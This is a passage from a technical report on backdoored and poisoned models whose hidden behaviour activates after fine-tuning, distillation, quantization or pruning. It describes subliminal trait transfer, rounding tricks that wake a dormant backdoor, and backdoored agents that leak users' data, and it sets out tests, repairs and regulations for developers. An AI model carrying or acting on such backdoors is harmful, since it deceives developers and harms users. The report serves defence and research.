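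Two other methods scanned only the ResNet-50 teacher, five times each. BAN, which disturbs a model's weights to expose a backdoor, returned four different classes across the five runs, all of them wrong. A2D, which measures how sensitive a model is to small adversarial changes in its input, found low sensitivity in every run.

The remaining three detectors, SCALE-UP, MDTD and TED, check individual images for signs that they set off a backdoor. All three failed to separate triggered images from clean ones. MDTD and TED scored below 0.06 on a scale where 1 means a detector catches every triggered image and raises no false alarms. These results are weak evidence of the detectors' quality, because the teacher classifies triggered images correctly and so shows no planted behaviour to detect.

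### Traits that pass without a trigger

A student model can also pick up habits from data that seems unrelated to those habits. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose cats more often than before the fine-tuning.

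The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. One proposed explanation is that a language model uses overlapping sets of weights for unrelated words, so training that makes certain numbers more likely can also make "cat" more likely. A different model would have different overlaps, so training it on the same numbers would not make "cat" more likely.

Many ordinary uses of distillation do not meet this condition, because the student is a smaller model with its own starting weights. But the condition can hold when a developer downloads a popular base model and fine-tunes it on text from someone else's version of the same model.

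Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning also depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and on the system prompt. The rank limits how many independent directions of change the adapter can make to each weight matrix, and the system prompt is the set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and generated 10,000 number lists for each dataset.

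The table shows how often a Qwen student model named wolves in its answers after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. An ordinary Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| LoRA rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

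The best rank varied by animal. Cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while dolphins did not transfer at all. Transfer disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

The system prompt can act much like a trigger, although nobody designed it as one. One Qwen student was trained with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, which is lower than usual. A test that used only the default prompt would therefore have missed the preference.

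Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a "fragile artifact" of LoRA settings and context. This fits their results, but it doesn't make the effect harmless, because so many developers use LoRA. It also may not apply to the most reliable transfer, which Cloud and colleagues found in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Most of these experiments measured harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they don't establish how easily a dangerous trait would transfer.

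A backdoor scan of the teacher would not show whether the distilled model is safe. A teacher that always prefers cats has no trigger to reconstruct, so the scanner could correctly report no backdoor. Someone who asked the teacher about animals would easily notice the preference, but it would be much harder to notice in the lists of numbers.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization needs no new training data, so the provider doesn't have to guess which dataset will be used. Many different weights round to the same value, so many different released models become the same model after quantization. A provider can therefore release a model that behaves well but whose quantized version doesn't.

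Suppose a sign classifier adds up three weights when the trigger is present and outputs "speed limit" if the total is above 0.8. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest tenth.

| Version | Three weights | Total | Output for a stop sign with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.78 | stop |
| Quantized | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90 | speed limit |

The provider could start from the quantized model, in which the backdoor is active. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the provider can change the full-precision weights within that range without affecting the quantized model. If the provider sets all three weights to 0.26, the released model answers correctly even when the trigger is present. A behavioural test of the released model would correctly find no active backdoor.

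Real models have billions of weights, and the provider must find values for them that keep the model useful both before and after rounding. Egashira and colleagues applied this idea to language models in work published in 2024 and 2025.

Rounding can also change a clean model's answer by accident. In the example, rounding can move the total by up to 0.15, so the answer is certain to stay the same only if the total is more than 0.15 away from 0.8.

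Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights that seem unimportant, can have the same effect. Suppose one weight of 0.85 pushes the classifier toward "speed limit" and a small weight of −0.06 pushes it back. Their total, 0.79, is too low to change the released model's answer from "stop". If the developer prunes the small weight, the total rises to 0.85, which activates the backdoor and changes the answer to "speed limit".

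Chen and colleagues credit Tian and colleagues with first demonstrating that both quantization and pruning can activate a hidden backdoor in this way. They also describe later research on attacks through quantization, and note that such backdoors often evade detection while inactive. General methods for removing backdoors may weaken these ones, but they require extra training or changes to the weights. Researchers have also designed defences specifically against backdoors that quantization activates, and Chen and colleagues call the results promising.

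A hub can check for backdoors activated by quantization more easily than for those activated by fine-tuning, because most developers use one of a few standard quantization methods, and many of these need no private data. The hub could apply the common methods itself and scan each resulting model, in which the backdoor would already be active. These scans would not cover unusual methods or detect backdoors that the scanner cannot recognise, but they would examine weights that developers deploy.

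## What a developer should test

No single test covers every attack on a derived model, but several tests take little compute compared with the training. The table lists the tests in the order a developer would use them.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version and load it safely | swapped files, malicious code, altered chat templates | anything in the weights | minutes |
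| Short trial, added noise, 4-bit copy | some behaviours that fine-tuning would activate | behaviours that need an unknown trigger | part of a training run, or less |
| Behaviour tests on the finished model | frequent failures outside the model's task | rare failures and unknown triggers | a few thousand answers |
| Comparison with a reference model | effects larger than the normal side effects of training | small effects and unknown triggers | a second training run |
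| Backdoor scan of the finished model | backdoors of a kind the scanner recognises | other kinds | varies, sometimes over a day |
| Repair | some backdoors that nobody has located | backdoors with an unexpected aim | more training, sometimes lower quality |
| Limits on deployment | harmful actions, whatever their cause | harmful text and wrong predictions | engineering time, lost features |

### Before training

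The developer should first check whether a model from a trusted provider would do the job, because using one would avoid most of the work below.

Otherwise, the developer should download one exact version, identified by its hash, and keep a copy. This guards against later changes like those Mir2k made. If the model is described as a copy of a well-known release, its weight files should have the same hashes as the originals.

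The developer should then load the weights from safetensors files, with an up-to-date library and with the provider's custom code switched off. The chat template needs a separate check, because fine-tuning usually leaves it in place. The developer can read it or replace it with the template from the model's original maker.

These precautions take minutes and address all the confirmed attacks on hubs described earlier, which used program code or chat templates. They don't protect against behaviour planted in the weights.

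### A short trial

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest a way to find behaviours that fine-tuning activates without completing a full training run. In their experiments, the planted behaviour emerged after a few hundred training steps, so a developer could train briefly, test the model, and stop if the test finds a problem. Their full runs had 2,000 steps of 32 examples each, so a 300-step trial would use 15% of the examples.

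The trial has to resemble the real training. A developer might use LoRA in the trial to save memory and then train all the weights in the real run. LoRA training on programming exercises hardly activated the advertising, so such a trial would probably have found nothing. The choice of data matters as much. A trial on general instructions would also have missed the advertising.

The simplest solution is to start the real run, save the weights after a few hundred steps, and test those. This needs no extra training, and the settings match automatically. A separate 300-step run is a poorer test because many training programs lower the learning rate to zero by the end of a run, so the rate in a short run reaches zero much sooner.

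A clean trial does not remove the need to test the finished model, since a behaviour could appear later in training.

### Noise and quantization as tests

The same researchers propose two tests that need no training. The developer either adds a small random number to each weight or stores the weights in 4 bits, then tests how the altered copy behaves. Fine-tuning also makes many small changes to the weights, so if a released model is close to the point where a planted behaviour appears, a different small change may also make it appear.

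They tried this on the 1B advertising model and on two weaker versions of the attack. In one, the provider used no noise while preparing the model, and in the other, the provider used noise but did not simulate fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the brand name.

| Change to the released model | Full attack | No practice with noise | No simulated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
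| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4-bit quantization | 91.8 | 55.5 | 0.9 |
| Noise, strength 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Noise, strength 1 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Noise, strength 2 | 99.1 | 94.5 | 2.5 |
| Noise, strength 3 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 19.4 |

On the full attack, both tests exposed the behaviour more clearly than fine-tuning did. The 4-bit copy advertised in 91.8% of its answers, compared with at most 48.3% after fine-tuning. Strong noise also exposed the version prepared without noise, so the test did not work only because the provider had used noise in preparing the model. But the disturbance has to be large enough, since a developer who tried only 8-bit quantization or weak noise would have found nothing.

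The last column shows that fine-tuning never activated the behaviour in models prepared with noise alone, even though the strongest noise produced it in 19.4% of answers. A positive result from a noise test can therefore reveal tampering, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning will activate the behaviour.

All of these results come from one small model and one planted behaviour, and the appendix that reports them doesn't show how an untampered model responds to the same noise. An untampered model is unlikely to start naming one restaurant chain when its weights change at random, so the missing comparison hardly matters for advertising. But it matters a great deal for harmful requests, because strong noise might damage an untampered model's ability to refuse them, and the developer could mistake this damage for an attack. To check for this, the developer can apply the same noise to a trusted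 model of the same kind and compare the two.

No published work appears to have tested this idea on SCAR, Poison-then-Hide or the other dormant backdoors described above, and it could fail on them. Most of them need a trigger, so a noisy copy would still behave normally on ordinary inputs. Also, SCAR's backdoor becomes active in a separate student, so disturbing the teacher's weights might not reveal it. A provider who expected the test could also try to prepare a model that passes it.

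A positive result is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a negative result is little evidence that the model is safe. A developer who plans to deploy a 4-bit model still needs to test the quantized copy, because that is the version users will run.

### Testing the finished model

After training, the developer should test the model exactly as users will receive it, with the final weights (after any quantization or merging of adapters) and the intended chat template, system prompt and tools. Small differences in this setup can hide a behaviour, as the default system prompt did with the Qwen student that favoured wolves.

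The tests must also go beyond the model's task. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that users who benchmark a fine-tuned model only on that task may never see the planted behaviour. Besides measuring how well a mathematics tutor solves problems, its developers should ask it ordinary questions about history or travel, send it harmful requests, and check whether it refuses reasonable ones. If the training data are confidential, they should also ask the model to repeat the data.

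Some planted behaviours are hard to recognise in a single answer. In one example from Gloaguen and colleagues, a user asked how to get around without a car. The model recommended public transport and added that many restaurants near the stations serve McDonald's. One such answer is odd but not alarming, whereas the same brand in half of 1,500 unrelated answers could not be a coincidence, so the developer needs to look at many answers together. The researchers could search for the brand name because they had planted it. A developer would have to count all names, links and repeated phrases, and look for any that are far more common than in a trusted model's answers.

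If a language model judges the answers automatically, a developer should also read a sample of answers and verdicts by hand before trusting the totals, because fine-tuning can make the judge less reliable. Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to decide whether answers were refusals, but had to drop the medical dataset from that experiment. Training on medical questions had taught the models to begin with "yes" or "no", even when the question did not call for it, and this interfered with the judge's verdicts.

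### Comparison with a trusted reference

To separate planted behaviour from the normal side effects of training, the developer can fine-tune a trusted model on the same data with the same settings, and compare how much each model changed:

excess change = (suspect after − suspect before) − (reference after − reference before)

The 3B models that Gloaguen and colleagues trained on math problems show how this works. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests that a model complied with.

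| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 3.1 | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| Reference | 4.4 | 24.2 | 19.8 |

The excess is 91.6 − 19.8 = 71.8 percentage points. Mathematics training explains a rise of about 20 points in the reference model, and in this case tampering explains the remaining 72.

The same calculation for all four datasets gives these excess changes, in percentage points:

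| Model | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 40.6 | 49.9 | 72.9 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3B | 45.8 | 48.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |

All eight excesses are large, but a developer also needs to know how large an excess can arise by chance. Sampling error is the smaller problem. If each of the four percentages in the mathematics example came from 300 requests, the excess would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

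Untampered models also differ from one another. Medical training lowered compliance by 5.1 points in the untampered 1B model and raised it by 18.1 points in the untampered 3B model. A developer who treated the 3B model as the suspect and the 1B model as the reference would find an excess of about 23 points, even though neither had been tampered with. The reference should therefore be as similar to the suspect as possible, ideally the model the provider claims to have built it from. An excess of 10 or 20 points is a reason to test further but does not prove tampering.

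Results can also vary between training runs with the same settings. When Gloaguen's team distilled a clean model's outputs on mathematics problems into the tampered advertising model, the brand name appeared in 17.0% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points over five runs. A clean result from one run doesn't show that another run is safe, so the developer has to test the weights that will be deployed.

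The comparison roughly doubles the amount of training. A developer could limit this by training the reference for only a few hundred steps and comparing it with the suspect at the same point. If the reference is trusted, it makes sense to deploy it instead of the suspect unless the suspect does something better, as the tampered Galician model did.

The comparison can miss even a large planted effect if the effect needs a trigger. On ordinary prompts, the advertising model that needed a keyword would have looked almost the same as the reference.

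### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer samples 1,500 prompts from the kind that users will send, and the finished model fails on none of them. By the same calculation as for a search of a hub, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 0.2% of similar prompts. The limit is again roughly 3 divided by the number checked:

| Prompts with no failure | Limit on the failure rate |
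|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure among the 1,500 would raise the limit to about 0.3%. Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on the product. In a service that answers a million questions a month, a 0.2% limit would allow up to 2,000 failures.

The calculation assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it recognises only 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.2% to 0.25%.

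The 0.2% limit applies only to prompts similar to those in the test. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 prompts and always works. A test of 1,500 prompts would have about an 86% chance of missing it. If only the attacker uses the trigger, no sample of ordinary prompts will contain it, however large the sample. The 0.2% limit would still be correct for ordinary prompts, but the model could fail every time the attacker wanted it to.

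To solve this problem, the developer needs a test that searches for triggers, which is the purpose of a backdoor scan. Running more prompts of the same kind can't solve it.

### Scanning the derived model

Chen and colleagues urge developers to run backdoor detection on every distilled student model, even when the teacher and the data both seem clean. This advice is sound because the backdoor is active in the student.

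A developer can also run Neural Cleanse on the finished classifier, using their clean images from each class. A hub can't do this for a general-purpose encoder, which doesn't yet have the classes that Neural Cleanse needs to test.

Chen and colleagues ran their detectors on teachers, so their experiments don't show that any detector would catch the backdoor in a student. Neural Cleanse might miss it, because it looks for an unusually small patch and SCAR's trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The pattern also causes errors in some clean models, so a scanner might give the same result for a student of a clean teacher. A developer who can train such a student should scan both students.

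The best direct evidence is still the mixed result from Jin and colleagues. CLIP-Inspector succeeded on CLIP models, but Neural Cleanse flagged only one of five fine-tuned ResNet-50 models. The attacker's class was not among the five that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious for that model, so the flag may have been a lucky false alarm. A cautious developer would still have rejected the model.

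If a scanner detected one in five backdoored models, a pass would divide the odds of a backdoor by only 1.25, even if the scanner never raised a false alarm. Scanning the derived model is still worthwhile, especially with a tool designed for its architecture, but a pass is one piece of evidence among several.

No one appears to have published a test of Microsoft's scanner on language models whose backdoor became active when a developer other than the provider fine-tuned them. Such a test would be useful because the scanner relies on the model reproducing the provider's poisoned examples, and fine-tuning on the developer's data might make that less likely.

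### Repair without detection

Since scanners miss backdoors, a developer might try to remove any that exist without finding them first. Fine-pruning failed to do this against Poison-then-Hide. When Jin and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned model, the backdoor returned as further training restored the accuracy. Pruning the released encoder before fine-tuning it on aerial photographs also failed to remove the backdoor. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 87.1% to 60.5%, with accuracy at 92.2%.

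With MIMIC, the result depends on the reference encoder and on when the developer makes the repair:

| Reference encoder | Model repaired | ASR after repair | ASR after more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Released | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Clean | Fine-tuned | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| Pruned copy of the suspect | Released | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| Pruned copy of the suspect | Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The low attack success rates after repairing the released encoder are little evidence that the repair worked, because the backdoor was dormant and the rate was already 0.01%. They should be compared with the 87.1% that the fine-tuned model reached without repair. Repairing the fine-tuned model worked best, as long as nobody trained it again. A developer should therefore make repair the last change to the weights and repeat the tests after any further training.

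*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for language models. The developer plants a second backdoor that has the same effect as the suspected one, using a trigger the developer chooses. For example, if the developer suspects that a hidden trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, the dummy trigger does the same. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, and hopes that this also disables the unknown backdoor.

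This could work if different backdoors produce the same behaviour through the same internal process. To check, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's internal signals at every layer, averaged over 50 requests, and compared the directions of the changes. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, backdoors of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and those of different types scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers caution that some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar answers.

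The table compares repair methods on Llama-3.1-8B. It shows the percentage of harmful requests with the unknown trigger that the model did not refuse.

| Method | Odd string as trigger | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
| Pruning | 74.7 | 91.9 | 70.7 |
| 4-bit quantization | 82.8 | 87.9 | 68.7 |
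| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

The dummy backdoor was clearly the most effective. BEEAR also did well against the odd string, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, the score rose slightly for all three triggers, though Mistral-7B's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. A 4-bit copy exposed FAB's dormant behaviour, but the quantization row shows that quantizing did little to weaken these active backdoors.

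Each percentage comes from only 99 requests, so 1.0% is one failure, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

The main limitation is that the developer must guess what the backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. They suggest planting and removing several dummies with different effects, but this would take more work and might reduce the model's quality. They also did not test an attacker who knows the method and designs a backdoor that uses a different internal mechanism from the dummy's.

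The developer of a chat model can easily anticipate that an attacker might want it to comply with harmful requests, so the method could be a reasonable precaution against that. It offers less protection against behaviour the developer has not imagined, such as praising an unknown product.

A side result suggests that a developer could extend the behaviour tests with little effort by adding a few strange words to harmful requests and checking whether the model becomes more compliant. Before any repair, the Llama model with an odd string as its trigger complied with 33.3% of harmful requests that contained the developer's own, unrelated trigger word, compared with 5.1% of requests with no trigger. For a Qwen model, the rates were 34.3% and 14.1%. The effect was much weaker for most of the other backdoors. Odd words may also confuse models without a backdoor, so the developer should run the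 same test on a trusted model for comparison.

### Limits on what the deployed model may do

Some backdoors will survive all of these steps, so the developer should also limit the harm a bad output can cause. Doing so doesn't require recognising the trigger.

Restricting what a model can do works best for agents. The backdoored agents that Boisvert and colleagues built sent users' private information to an attacker's server. If the software around an agent lets it contact only approved servers, it blocks that message, even though the backdoor still works. The developer can also withhold data that the agent doesn't need and require a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to strangers. An attacker may still find a route through an approved service, such as a public comment form, so the developer should check each permission carefully.

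Such limits do less when the model's answer can itself cause the harm. A tumour classifier that wrongly reports "no tumour" does harm without contacting any server. The developer could have a pathologist review a share of the negative results, but reviewing all of them would remove much of the reason for using the classifier. A chatbot that recommends a brand is even harder to contain, because each answer may be acceptable on its own.

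Logs help in both cases. If someone later reports a backdoor in the released model, the developer can search old inputs for the trigger and find out who was affected.

### Guidance and law

Official guidance broadly supports testing a model after modifying it, but leaves the choice of tests to the developer. NIST's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) suggests that organisations reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it.

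OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends checking the signatures and file hashes of third-party models in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). It also recommends red-teaming these models, or deliberately trying to make them fail, especially in the uses the developer has planned. It warns that a provider can fine-tune a model to do well on published benchmarks.

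The European standards body ETSI comes closest to an explicit rule for retesting. In its AI security standard, EN 304 223, it tells developers to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. It also tells them to treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. Fine-tuning a downloaded model would reasonably count as such an update. But the standard binds a developer only if a contract or regulation refers to it.

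The EU AI Act is binding, but it does not require a new test after every fine-tuning run. It has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the legal duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

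The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, matter more to most developers. Once they apply, a company will have to test such a system before putting it on the market, whoever trained the underlying model. Where appropriate, the system's security measures must also address "model poisoning", which the Act describes as an attack on pre-trained components. If someone later modifies the system substantially, it must go through a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. Fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance.

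None of these four documents prescribes a backdoor scan of the derived model, a comparison with a reference, or a maximum attack success rate.
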